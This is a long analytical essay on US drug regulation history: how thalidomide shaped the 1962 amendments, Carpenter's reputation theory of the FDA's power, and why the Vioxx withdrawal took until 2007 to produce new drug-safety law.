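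Barbara Moulton, a former FDA doctor who had criticised the agency in testimony to the Senate, told Kelsey it would be easier to declare the application incomplete. The company would then have to supply more information, and the 60 days would start again. Kelsey did so on 10 November 1960. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, telephoned her repeatedly, brought more data to Washington in December and complained in January to her superiors, who left her in charge of the case.

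Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence. Four of his patients had developed numbness, cramps and other signs of nerve damage after taking thalidomide every night for more than a year. Merrell had not told her about the nerve damage, although the drug's British distributor had been printing a warning since August 1960. During the Second World War Kelsey had studied how drugs can pass from a pregnant woman to the fetus, so she asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy.

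Kelsey did not know that babies in West Germany were being born with hands growing almost directly from their shoulders. Doctors in Germany and Australia independently traced these defects to thalidomide in late 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug from the German market. Merrell formally withdrew its American application in March 1962. Thalidomide caused an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide.

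Thalidomide still harmed some babies in the United States. Before 1962, as *Orphans in the Market* explains, a company could freely give an unapproved drug to qualified researchers if it labelled the drug experimental. Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. Swann counts about 17 American babies with the characteristic limb defects. About ten of these cases came from Merrell's supposed trial, and the rest from tablets that parents had obtained abroad.

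### The leak to the *Washington Post*

The facts about thalidomide were available in Washington for months before they affected Kefauver's bill. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, had seen affected babies in Europe. In April 1962 she described them to Kelsey and another FDA doctor, and later to Congress. The *New York Times* and the Associated Press ran a few reports, but the story spread no further.

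After the defeat in committee, Kefauver's staff gave the story of Kelsey's review to Morton Mintz, a reporter at the *Washington Post*. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, quoted in the magazine Asterisk, calls this "a carefully timed leak". Mintz confirmed the details with the FDA, and on 15 July the paper ran his article on its front page under a headline calling Kelsey a "heroine". Readers learned that one named official had protected their own families from a danger, and newspapers across the country picked up the story.

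Thalidomide fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. The harm had built up over several years, and some policymakers knew about it before most of the public did. The news reached the public suddenly because Kefauver's staff chose when to release the story. They were policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense, with a bill ready, but they also helped open the policy window themselves.

### From the article to the signature

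The bill became law less than three months after Mintz's article.

- **15 July:** the *Washington Post* publishes the article.
- **1 August:** Kennedy warns at a press conference that thalidomide may still be in people's medicine cabinets.
- **3 August:** Kennedy sends Eastland amendments to strengthen S. 1552.
- **7 August:** Kennedy gives Kelsey a medal for distinguished federal service.
- **Mid-August:** officials and industry lawyers renegotiate the bill, and the Judiciary Committee approves a stronger version.
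- **23 August:** the Senate passes the bill unanimously.
- **27 September:** the House passes its own version.
- **10 October:** Kennedy signs the final act.

With the amendments of 3 August, Kennedy promised Americans in his *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1962) that any drug on the market would be "safe and effective for its intended use". Ellenbogen had drafted nearly all of the amendments' text over two consecutive nights, and typists delivered it to the White House before dawn. He could work that fast partly because he had been drafting provisions on the same subjects since 1960.

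John Blair, Kefauver's chief economist, represented the senator in the August negotiations. Cohen and Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department spoke for the administration. More than once, Katzenbach took Cutler into the next room and came back with a joint proposal. They agreed that drugs the FDA had already cleared for safety could stay on sale, but after two years the agency could withdraw any that lacked evidence of efficacy.

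Non-prescription medicines that had never needed FDA clearance remained in dispute. The Proprietary Association, which had fought the food and drug bill in the 1930s, demanded a permanent exemption for those already on sale, as long as their makers did not change the label claims. Cohen and Katzenbach refused, but the committee granted the exemption. Even at the height of the alarm over thalidomide, a well-organised industry could win on a point that few newspaper readers would notice.

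On 23 August the Senate added an amendment allowing the government to require animal tests before a company tried a drug on people. Kefauver tried one last time to restore a provision to lower prices, but lost the vote. *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, a newspaper report, included both votes in its headline.

The Congressional Record (1962) for the same day shows that Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut introduced a separate bill, co-sponsored by Kefauver, to control barbiturates and amphetamines, which Kennedy had also requested in April. Dodd spoke of an "epidemic" among the young and described a boy with no criminal record who had stabbed a taxi driver to death after four months on barbiturates. He had been calling for such controls for 15 months. Although the Senate was about to pass a drug safety law unanimously, Congress did not adopt the controls until 1965.

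### What was old, what was new and what Congress dropped

Most of the act's provisions existed in some form before the thalidomide story broke.

| Provision | Origin | Result in October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a new drug works | Kefauver's bill | Kept, with a definition of "substantial evidence" |
| No sale without the FDA's approval | Kefauver's bill | Kept, after the committee had weakened it in June |
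| Generic names on labels and advertisements | Kefauver's bill | Kept, in type at least half as large as the brand name |
| Adverse effects in advertisements to doctors | Kefauver's bill | Kept, under FDA control |
| Government testing of all antibiotics | Kefauver's bill and the department's 1960 draft | Kept for human medicines |
| Manufacturing standards | Kefauver's bill and the department's 1960 draft | Kept for all drugs |
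| Reports of adverse reactions | The department's 1960 draft | Kept |
| Registration, with inspection every two years | Industry proposal, June 1962 | Kept in place of federal licences |
| Animal tests before trials on people | Added after thalidomide | Included |
| Patients' consent to trials | Added after thalidomide | Included, with an exception |
| Compulsory licensing of patents | Kefauver's bill | Dropped |
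| Limits on patents for modified drugs | Kefauver's bill | Dropped |
| Federal licences for drug makers | Kefauver's bill | Dropped |
| Controls on barbiturates and amphetamines | Kennedy's letter of April 1962 | Left to a separate bill |

The idea of supervising drug trials may be older than the table suggests, because Swann says Kefauver's bill had already proposed stronger FDA control over them. The rule on consent had an exception for cases where doctors considered obtaining it not feasible or against the patient's interests.

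In 1938, Congress had left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. In 1962, it partly reversed that decision by giving the FDA responsibility for regulating prescription drug advertisements.

The definition of "substantial evidence" became one of the act's most important sentences. The industry had offered the phrase in June as a milder alternative to what the FDA wanted. The final act defined it as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA later interpreted this as requiring controlled clinical trials, in which researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not.

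### A remedy for a different problem

The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the law that Congress was now replacing. The most important new rule, which required proof that a drug worked, would probably not have stopped thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative. Merrell could have tested it on adults who had trouble sleeping and shown that they slept better, without learning anything about its effects on a fetus.

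It is reasonable to argue that safety and efficacy belong together, because every drug carries some risk and a patient should not have to accept any risk from a drug that does nothing. Swann says that before 1962, FDA officials sometimes used this reasoning to judge that a particular drug could not be safe unless it was effective. But the argument was just as strong before thalidomide became known.

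Other parts of the act addressed more directly what had gone wrong. Kelsey had needed to answer Merrell within 60 days each time, and one missed deadline could have put the drug on sale. The act removed that danger by requiring the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. The rules on animal tests and consent responded to the way Merrell had given an experimental drug to thousands of patients. Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) reported that the animal tests would include pregnant animals.

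A narrower bill on approval deadlines and experimental drugs would have matched the harm better. In Kingdon's theory, advocates can couple a problem with a proposal they wrote for another purpose, which helps explain why Congress passed a broader bill. Kefauver's efficacy rule came from an inquiry into prices and misleading advertisements. Once the public was worried about dangerous drugs, the rule's supporters could present it as a safety measure, and few members of Congress wanted to argue in public about the difference.

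Not every proposal that was ready benefited in the same way. Compulsory licensing had detailed text and a determined sponsor who was getting more public attention than at any time since the hearings began. But nobody could plausibly say that patents had caused birth defects, and the companies that opposed licensing kept opposing it.

Accounts of the act differ over how much thalidomide mattered. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* says that Congress would not have passed the amendments without it, and *Time* likewise credited the national shock rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation. Scroop argues that Kefauver's hearings were important because they produced the act. Both views can be right if most of the act's content came from the hearings and Congress passed it because of thalidomide.

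Congress might have passed a drug law even without thalidomide. In June, the Judiciary Committee had accepted a bill that required some evidence of efficacy, and the industry was willing to tolerate it. Thalidomide clearly strengthened that bill. The final act ended automatic approval, defined the evidence a company needed, and let the FDA challenge older drugs. But it did nothing to advance Kefauver's original aim of lowering drug prices. Time magazine expected the law to lower no prices and thought it might raise some by a few cents.

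## Did disasters or the FDA's reputation give the agency its power?

Before 1938, the FDA mostly pursued bad medicines after they had gone on sale. By the end of 1962, no company could sell a new drug without the agency's approval. Both laws behind this change followed drug disasters, so most histories credit the disasters. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks they deserve much less credit. In his view, FDA officials already wanted more power and gained it because Congress and the public had come to trust the FDA.

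The answer affects how much a pre-drafted bill can achieve. If disasters move Congress to act, supporters need to have a bill ready and wait for a disaster. If Carpenter is right, they also need an agency that legislators trust to carry out the law.

### The case for disasters

*Power to the People or to the Professionals* (Melnick, 2011), a review of Carpenter's work, describes the conventional history as a series of shocks from outside the agency. It begins with *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about filthy meatpacking plants, which helped bring about the 1906 act. The elixir deaths and thalidomide follow, and then the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, which led the FDA to speed up access to drugs for dying patients.

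People with very different politics accept this history. Paul Wax, a doctor who studied the elixir deaths, told The Scientist that "it took a disaster like this to get the senators to vote", although the delay by then was in the House. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that government gains new powers after each crisis, real or imagined, and that these powers become the starting point for the next expansion.

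The best evidence for the view that disasters gave the FDA its power is how little Congress did before them. Supporters of a new food and drug law had a sponsor, a text and a publicity campaign from 1933, but Congress did not enact one until eight months after the first elixir deaths. In June 1962 a Senate committee weakened Kefauver's bill, then strengthened it in August, after the public had learned about thalidomide.

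The account is less persuasive as a general theory, because scholars have used it so broadly that a historian could find a crisis before almost any law. Carpenter and Gisela Sin observe in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars have applied it to sudden accidents such as the Bhopal gas leak, to birth defects that appeared over several years, and even to the publication of a report on car safety.

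### What Carpenter means by reputation and power

Bureaucratic reputation is what an agency's audiences believe about its competence and character. The FDA's audiences include patients, doctors, scientists, drug companies, judges and members of Congress. Carpenter divides reputation into four aspects, which the former FDA official Henry Miller sets out as questions in Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review:

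- **Performance:** did the agency get it right?
- **Technical skill:** does it have the knowledge and methods to get it right?
- **Procedure:** does it follow the steps that law and science require?
- **Moral standing:** does it show compassion for the people its decisions affect, and is it free of improper influence?

An agency can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the 1980s, patients with AIDS and cancer attacked the FDA's moral standing, because they could die while its reviewers followed careful procedures. According to Asterisk, Carpenter believes these attacks changed the agency's behaviour far more than economists' and companies' complaints that it approved drugs too slowly.

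He also distinguishes three kinds of power. Directive power is the ability to tell a company to do something, such as recall a product. Gatekeeping power comes from premarket review. Conceptual power is the ability to shape the ideas other people use. For example, Congress required "well-controlled investigations" in 1962 but gave little guidance on what they were. FDA scientists largely defined the term themselves, and companies and universities organised their research accordingly.

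In a draft introduction to his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2007) argues that reputation and power reinforce each other. The FDA has fewer resources than most government agencies, but companies know it can refuse their products, so they try to anticipate what it wants. Merck earned the agency's trust partly by abandoning doubtful drugs early, and often received fairly quick approvals in return. Merrell, which applied to sell thalidomide, faced much more suspicion.

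The FDA could also affect a company without making a decision. In 1987 a suggestion that one of the agency's advisory panels had doubts about Genentech's first major drug cut the company's stock market value by a quarter overnight. Keith Whittington, a political scientist at Princeton University, describes this in Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*.

A good reputation does not always lead to good decisions. Miller points out that a harmful drug on the market attracts attention and can end a regulator's career, while few people notice when the agency delays a useful one. Officials who want to protect their reputation therefore have a reason to delay. Carpenter largely agrees that the agency is cautious because it fears damaging its reputation, but he is less critical of the results.

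### Carpenter's argument in four steps

Carpenter's explanation of the 1938 and 1962 laws begins with what the agency wanted. Asterisk's reviewer, a former FDA official, writes that before the elixir deaths the agency had been pushing for authority to approve drugs. This is doubtful because the FDA's own list of what it sought after Roosevelt's election, though incomplete, does not include approval of new drugs, nor did any of Copeland's bills before the deaths.

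The argument fits 1962 better. The head of the FDA had asked for a rule on efficacy two years before thalidomide became news. Melnick adds that FDA officials already considered efficacy in practice, because they judged whether a drug was safe for its intended use.

Next, the agency performed well in public. During the search for the elixir, FDA officials flew around the country with reporters in what became known as a "nationwide race with death". The agency deserved praise, but ACSH, an American advocacy group on science and health, also credits the Tulsa Medical Society, the American Medical Association (AMA), local health departments, Western Union, the telephone company and Massengill itself. In 1962 the agency drew praise for Frances Kelsey's refusal to clear thalidomide. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter called this the "most vivid event" in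 building the agency's reputation.

The agency and its allies then influenced how people understood the event. Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace's report to Congress on the elixir deaths included a photograph of one victim, six-year-old Joan Nidiffer of Oklahoma, and her mother's letter to President Roosevelt. According to *Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015), Wallace presented the deaths as avoidable and argued for changing the law to prevent more. FDA officials called for a "governmental licensing system" for new drugs, which the drafters of the 1933 bill had rejected.

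The evidence for this step in 1962 is the leak to the *Washington Post*. Melnick attributes the leak to congressional staff promoting "the FDA's legislation", but both the bill and the staff were Kefauver's. Counting the staff as the agency's allies credits the FDA with a campaign it did not run.

The final step, that Congress trusted the agency with new powers, is the hardest to prove because members could vote for a bill without admiring the FDA. In 1938 Congress gave the agency authority over new drugs but denied it control of advertising and let companies challenge its regulations in court. Members may have trusted the FDA to examine medicines but been wary of it in other matters.

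### Who died, and who heard about it?

Carpenter's account of 1937 depends partly on who the victims were. If the press had largely ignored the deaths until officials publicised that of a white child, the officials were responsible for much of the public reaction. Melnick, summarising Carpenter's book, writes that African-American men who had taken the elixir for venereal disease were "by far the most numerous victims". Asterisk's reviewer describes them as "predominantly African-American men" and writes that the deaths received limited news coverage because the media largely ignored this group.

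Whittington, reviewing the same book, agrees that the press at first played down the deaths as a story about Black southerners with venereal disease. But he calls that account "not particularly accurate", because Massengill had sold the elixir nationally, for many illnesses and especially for children. Gaw writes that the victims were "mostly children".

The Scientist's count of 71 adults and 34 children rules out a majority of children among the victims. African-American men could have been a majority only if they made up at least 53 of the 71 adults. US Deadly Events' *Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning due to addition of diethylene glycol*, a list compiled from newspapers and other accounts, identifies eight Mississippi victims: four men, three women and a seven-year-old girl. Eight people from one state are weak evidence about the whole country, but they make it look less likely that men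 were such a large share of the adult victims. African-American men may still have been the largest single group.

News of the deaths travelled quickly. On 19 October 1937, eight days after the AMA first heard from Tulsa, the United Press Association's *American Chemical Preparation* carried the story from Chicago to New Zealand, reporting that nine of ten patients treated in Tulsa had died. Time's *Medicine* column, which counted 41 deaths, told American readers that a food and drug bill that failed in the previous session would have made Massengill liable to federal prosecution. These reports show how far the news spread, but not how many people followed it. They also show that journalists could connect the deaths to the stalled bill without much help from the FDA.

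Wallace used the photograph selectively but did not misrepresent the disaster, because about a third of the victims were children. Officials chose the victim most likely to win sympathy from white voters and legislators, which probably made the deaths more useful politically. It is much less certain that Congress would have ignored more than 100 poisonings without the photograph.

### Testing the two accounts

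The two accounts lead to different expectations about when the FDA should gain power, what the new laws should contain and which agency should benefit.

| | If disasters explain the laws | If reputation explains them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | New powers come soon after disasters | Power grows with trust, even in quiet years | The laws followed disasters, but the FDA also expanded its role between them |
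| Content | The law addresses the harm | The law contains what the agency already wanted | The 1938 drug clause matched the harm; the 1962 efficacy rule did not |
| Agency | Any capable agency could receive the power | The most trusted agency receives it | The FDA gained control over new drugs, but in 1938 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) kept control of advertising |

Some of Carpenter's best evidence on timing comes from the years between the two laws, when the FDA adopted several practices that no disaster had led Congress to order. During the 1950s, the agency began requiring companies to get its approval for package inserts and marketing brochures. It also demanded full applications for lower doses of drugs it had already cleared, and weighed each drug's benefits against its risks.

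Melnick goes too far in concluding from the book that the 1962 amendments "merely legitimated" a power over efficacy that the FDA already had. Critics had a serious argument that the 1938 act did not let the agency judge whether drugs worked, and companies could have tested that argument in court until the 1962 law settled the matter. The law also ended automatic approval, which officials could not have done by reinterpreting the word "safe".

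The FDA's own goals do not easily explain the content of the 1938 law, because the law's main new power was a response to the elixir deaths and did not come from the agency's earlier bills. Carpenter's account fits the 1962 efficacy rule better, since FDA officials had wanted that rule before thalidomide became news.

Congress's choice of the FDA is weak evidence that the agency's reputation gave it its power. The FDA already enforced federal drug law, so Congress would probably have chosen it whatever its reputation. The AMA had more experience judging new medicines, because its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry had been awarding a seal of approval since 1905, but Congress was unlikely to give a private association a legal veto.

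Advertising is a better test, because the FDA and the FTC were competing for the same authority. The House chose the FTC in January 1938, three months after the FDA had recovered most of the elixir. In 1962 Congress transferred prescription drug advertising to the FDA. Carpenter would expect this change if the FDA's reputation had grown since 1938, but Congress was also responding to years of hearings about misleading advertisements.

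Neither the disaster account nor the reputation account gives industry much of a role. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) examined three explanations for the 1906 act: the public interest, capture by industry, and the manipulation of information by federal officials. The 1902 law shows why industry's role should be considered. It gave the job of inspecting vaccine makers to the Hygienic Laboratory, which was not a famous agency, and the largest vaccine makers probably wanted the law.

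### Were both needed?

Defenders of the disaster account can fairly say that the FDA's reputation wasn't enough to get a new law through Congress between 1933 and 1937. But earlier harm, such as the deaths from the weight-loss drug dinitrophenol, hadn't been enough either. The elixir killed more than 100 people within weeks, and a federal agency was ready to explain how a new law could prevent a repeat.

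Junod's view falls between the two accounts. She doubts that the 1938 act could have passed without the public support the FDA had helped to build, but adds that the drug crisis pushed it into law. Her view also fits Kingdon's theory. In Kingdon's terms, Carpenter describes how officials coupled a proposal to a disaster, which does not make the disaster unimportant.

The two explanations are even harder to separate in 1962. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide was seen as a triumph only because the drug had harmed thousands of children elsewhere. If the drug had been harmless, the same decision might have looked like needless delay. The disaster therefore created much of the reputation that supposedly explains the law. An earlier disaster had also influenced Kelsey. As a graduate student in Chicago, she had helped with the animal tests that identified the poison in the elixir, and she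 later recalled that the work and the change in the law had made "a deep impression" on her.

Two laws are too few to measure how much each cause contributed. The deaths better explain when Congress acted and why the 1938 law included the new-drug clause. Reputation better explains what happened between and after the laws, when a small agency persuaded companies and scientists to accept demands that Congress had never specified.

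### What happened when trust fell

Carpenter wrote in 2010 that the FDA's reputation and its power over medicines had both "waned appreciably". The share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

It is less clear that the FDA's power fell. Miller argued in 2010 that the agency had become more powerful. Congress had recently allowed it to dictate the wording of drug labels and to require further trials after approval, and had greatly increased its budget. Melnick notes that Congress had also given it authority over tobacco. According to Asterisk, its staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019. For much of two decades, the agency gained legal powers and resources while the public trusted it less than before. Melnick admires Carpenter's book but finds it hard to see how a theory based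 on reputation explains the decline.

Carpenter could reply that the public is only one of the FDA's audiences. Scientists and foreign governments continued to respect the agency, and from 2015 China modelled its drug reforms partly on the FDA's methods. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because an agency with many audiences will nearly always have one that still respects it.

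The COVID-19 pandemic showed that good performance does not guarantee a good reputation. The FDA made early mistakes with tests but authorised effective vaccines in record time. Its reputation then fell sharply as opinion about the vaccines divided along political lines.

By 2025 the FDA had lost an estimated 15% of its employees to staff cuts, and many experienced leaders had left. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who ran the department that oversees the FDA, openly distrusted the agency, and the agency's political leaders overruled staff decisions. Robert Califf, a former head of the agency, said that "the FDA as we've known it is finished".

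These events partly support Carpenter, since an agency that fewer people trust has fewer defenders when politicians attack it. But the administration was hostile to experts across the government, and Asterisk's reviewer blames a wider collapse of trust in institutions. The FDA might have suffered similar cuts even with a better reputation.

The cuts left the ban on selling unapproved drugs in place. Gatekeeping power written into a statute can survive a loss of public trust, at least for a time. Conceptual power is more fragile because it depends on experienced reviewers whose judgement companies and scientists respect, and Congress cannot replace them just by keeping the law.

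## Why did the withdrawal of Vioxx take three years to produce a law?

On 30 September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that about 20 million people had reportedly taken, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress did not pass a law in response until September 2007, when it gave the FDA new powers over medicines already on sale. In 1962 it had passed one less than three months after the thalidomide story broke.

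By March 2005, senators had already identified most of the powers that the FDA would gain in 2007. The law took until 2007 because they disagreed about how far to reorganise the agency, waited for an expert report, and had no deadline until a programme that funded much of the FDA's work came up for renewal.

### What the trials showed

Vioxx (rofecoxib) belonged to a new class of painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Doctors hoped these drugs would be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers such as naproxen, which can cause ulcers and bleeding. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Laboratory data had suggested a possible risk to the heart, according to the Senate Finance Committee hearing transcript *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). FDA staff found no clear sign of this risk in the records of about 5,000 patients, but one reviewer wrote that more data would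 be needed to settle the question.

Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR to find out whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, at least twice the usual dose. Twenty people in the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with four in the naproxen group. The paper that reported the trial in November 2000 left out three of the twenty. The journal's editors later found that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the missing cases more than four months before publication (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005, *Expression of Concern*).

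The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so either Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it. Merck favoured the second explanation, but naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference, which seems a lot for a common painkiller. However, there were so few cases that the true heart attack rate on Vioxx could have been anywhere from about 1.7 to 20 times the rate on naproxen.

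A Merck trial testing whether Vioxx could stop growths in the colon from coming back settled the question of the drug's cardiovascular risk. Merck gave 2,586 people either 25 milligrams a day or a placebo. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* that 46 people taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking the placebo. That was about seven extra cases a year for every 1,000 people. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment, and naproxen could not explain it because the comparison was with a placebo. Merck phoned the FDA on 27 September 2004 and withdrew the drug three days later, when about two million patients were taking it.

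### How many people did Vioxx harm?

David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, had been studying the same question with Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer in California. His team compared patients on Vioxx with patients on Celebrex, a rival COX-2 inhibitor. Heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths were 3.7 times as common with high doses of Vioxx and 1.5 times as common with lower doses. The team estimated from these results that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra cases across the United States.

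In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) gave the Senate Finance Committee a much higher estimate of 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases and said that 30% to 40% of these people had probably died. He reached this range by applying the risks seen in Merck's two trials to Americans who had taken the drug. He compared the harm to between 500 and 900 airliners falling from the sky.

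Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the FDA's Office of New Drugs, replied that "these are not real deaths" but the product of a mathematical model. She pointed out that the same proportion of patients had died in both VIGOR groups. She also said that Vioxx was the only drug of its kind with a clearly proven benefit for the stomach.

Her objection to the model is weak, because doctors usually cannot tell which heart attacks a drug caused, so any national estimate has to come from a model. Better reasons to doubt Graham's higher range are that the risk in VIGOR was very uncertain and that the colon trial found no difference during the first 18 months, so people who took Vioxx briefly may not have faced the added risk. But the estimate of 28,000 may be too low, because it used Celebrex for comparison, and in February 2005 the FDA's outside advisers concluded that the whole class of drugs, which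 includes Celebrex, raised the risk of heart attack or stroke.

Even 28,000 cases would far exceed the harm from the elixir in 1937. But these were ordinary heart attacks, mostly in people who might have had one anyway. No family could be sure that Vioxx was responsible, whereas thalidomide caused injuries visible in photographs. Merck had also already withdrawn the drug, so Congress did not have to act quickly to protect patients.

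### What the FDA could not order

The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000, and its advisers discussed them in February 2001, but the warning did not reach the drug's label until April 2002. Kweder explained in the Senate HELP Committee's *FDA's Drug Approval Process* (2005), the transcript of a March 2005 hearing, that the agency could not dictate a label's wording and had to negotiate it. Merck rejected many of the FDA's proposals, and the FDA rejected most of Merck's. Such talks normally took a few months at most.

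The FDA also could not order a company to run a new trial of a drug already on sale. Kweder had told the Finance Committee in November that the FDA's vigilance in "requiring" long-term trials had led to the withdrawal. In March she agreed that the agency had no power to require one. It could ask for one, and companies often said yes, but hundreds of the studies they had promised remained unfinished, according to American Medical News (2007).

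The FDA could also move to take a drug off the market, and companies usually gave in when it did. But that was a drastic step for a medicine that helped many patients, and the agency had few options between persuasion and withdrawal.

Graham thought the way the FDA was organized was a more basic problem than its missing powers. The office that approved a drug also decided what to do if it later proved dangerous, so to act against the drug, its staff had to admit that they might have made a mistake. The safety office where he worked could only try to persuade them. He testified that managers had pressed him to change his conclusions about high doses of Vioxx, and that one had called his study "a scientific rumor" eight days before the withdrawal. If he was right, new legal powers would achieve little as long as the same officials decided when to use them.

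The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found evidence for both explanations. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006) suggested that Congress consider letting the FDA require studies after approval. But it also found that the FDA had no clear criteria for deciding when to act on a safety problem, and that two of its offices communicated poorly.

### Two rival bills

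Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, who chaired the Finance Committee, agreed with Graham. In 2005 he and Christopher Dodd of Connecticut proposed a separate centre within the FDA to oversee drugs after approval. Graham recalled that an expert panel had recommended an independent safety operation in the late 1970s, long before Vioxx.

Grassley could hold hearings because his committee oversaw Medicare and Medicaid, which had paid for a great deal of Vioxx. But the Senate's health committee handled legislation on the FDA, and its chairman, Michael Enzi, opposed splitting the agency's work. Enzi argued that officials should weigh a drug's risks and benefits together, and he warned his colleagues against overreacting. In August 2006 he and Edward Kennedy introduced a rival bill that would give the FDA more power but leave its structure alone.

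Both pairs of senators introduced new versions of their bills early in 2007. The table compares these with the recommendations of the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health. It draws on the side-by-side comparison in the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety* (2007).

| | Grassley and Dodd | Enzi and Kennedy | Institute of Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
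| Who acts on risks after approval | A new centre within the FDA | The existing drug centre | The existing centre, with its safety office sharing authority |
| Main method | Orders for studies, label changes and limits on distribution | A risk plan for every new drug, which the FDA could tighten | Power to require studies, warnings and limits on distribution |
| Fines | $250,000 for the first 30 days, then doubling every 30 days | Up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per case | Yes, but no amounts |
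| Funding | Taxes | Fees from drug companies | Preferably taxes |

The bills had a lot in common. Both would have let the FDA require studies and punish companies that did not complete them. Kennedy had already called for that power at a hearing in March 2005, along with control over labels and stricter rules on advisers' conflicts of interest. Kweder said there that more power over labels would be "very helpful", but she thought the FDA would need to order a trial only in extreme circumstances.

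### The Institute of Medicine report

The FDA announced in November 2004 that it would ask the Institute of Medicine to study the drug safety system. Graham told senators not to expect "anything meaningful or effective" from the study. When Kweder suggested leaving the question of an independent safety office to the Institute, Senator Max Baucus of Montana said he would not "punt this down the road". Kweder then said she had no objection to such an office and that the idea was worth a careful look.

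In March 2005 Kweder expected the study to begin in another six months, and the Institute did not release its report until September 2006. Meanwhile, the FDA could say that it was already making changes, because it had set up a Drug Safety Oversight Board in 2005, though the board consisted largely of FDA officials. The GAO doubted that the board could give neutral advice, according to California Healthline's *FDA Postmarket Rx Safety Surveillance Insufficient, GAO Finds*.

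In the Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), the committee did not try to judge whether there was a drug safety crisis. It found that the FDA had too little money, unclear legal powers and an unhealthy working culture in its drug centre. Its 25 recommendations included the following:

- Congress should let the FDA require studies, warnings and limits on distribution, and enforce these with fines.
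- The safety office should share authority over safety decisions after a drug's approval.
- New drugs should carry a special symbol, normally for two years, and the FDA should restrict advertising to consumers during that time.
- The FDA should review the evidence on each new drug within five years of approving it.
- Companies should register their trials publicly and post the results.
- Most members of each advisory committee should have no significant financial ties to the companies affected.
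- The head of the FDA should serve a six-year term.

The committee did not recommend a separate safety centre. It said one might become necessary if its other reforms fell short, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*. This weakened Grassley's case because supporters of Enzi's approach could now cite an independent panel that had studied the problem and chosen to keep the drug centre whole.

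### The deadline

Since 1992, drug companies had paid the FDA fees to help it review their applications faster. Congress authorised the fees for five years at a time, and the current authorisation was due to expire on 1 October 2007. The fees had grown from 9.7% of the FDA's budget for human drugs in 1994 to 44.7% in 2007. If Congress had let them lapse without providing other money, the agency would have lost a large part of its funding. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010) calls the renewal of user fees the "primary impetus" for the 2007 act.

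The deadline took away the usual advantage of delay, because drug companies needed a bill to renew the fees that paid for the staff who reviewed their products. In May, Loew (2007) testified for the industry's main trade association that the drug safety system was already "robust and effective". But she supported renewing the fees, with about $150 million over five years for safety work and 82 more staff to do it.

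Reformers had anticipated the date. The Institute of Medicine's committee ended its summary by noting that negotiations over the fees had begun, and it asked Congress to write safety goals into the renewal. Democrats had also won control of Congress in November 2006, which made Kennedy chairman of the health committee.

The Senate passed its bill on 9 May 2007 and the House passed its own on 11 July. Negotiators merged the two, and President George W. Bush signed the combined bill on 27 September, four days before the fees would have expired.

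### What the act kept and dropped

| Proposal | Result in the 2007 act |
|---|---|
| Power to require studies after approval | Adopted, with conditions |
| Power to order label changes | Adopted, with deadlines |
| Risk plans | Adopted, but only for drugs where the FDA thinks one is necessary |
| Fines | Adopted |
| Public registration and results of trials | Adopted for many trials |
| More money for safety | Adopted, including $225 million in extra company fees over five years |
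| Equal authority for the safety office | Left out, though the FDA must consult the office on some decisions |
| Separate safety centre | Left out |
| Symbol on new drugs and a limit on their advertising | Left out |
| Six-year term for the head of the FDA | Left out |

The new rules on labels closely match what had gone wrong with Vioxx. U.S. Congress' *110th Congress Public Law 85* (2007) gives a company that learns of a safety concern from the FDA 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it disagrees. Discussions should normally last no more than another 30 days. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. The process should take about three months, compared with the 14 months that Merck and the FDA spent negotiating.

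The FDA's power to require studies is more limited. It must first find that reports of side effects and its own monitoring would not answer the question. It can require a clinical trial only if a less burdensome kind of study would not be enough.

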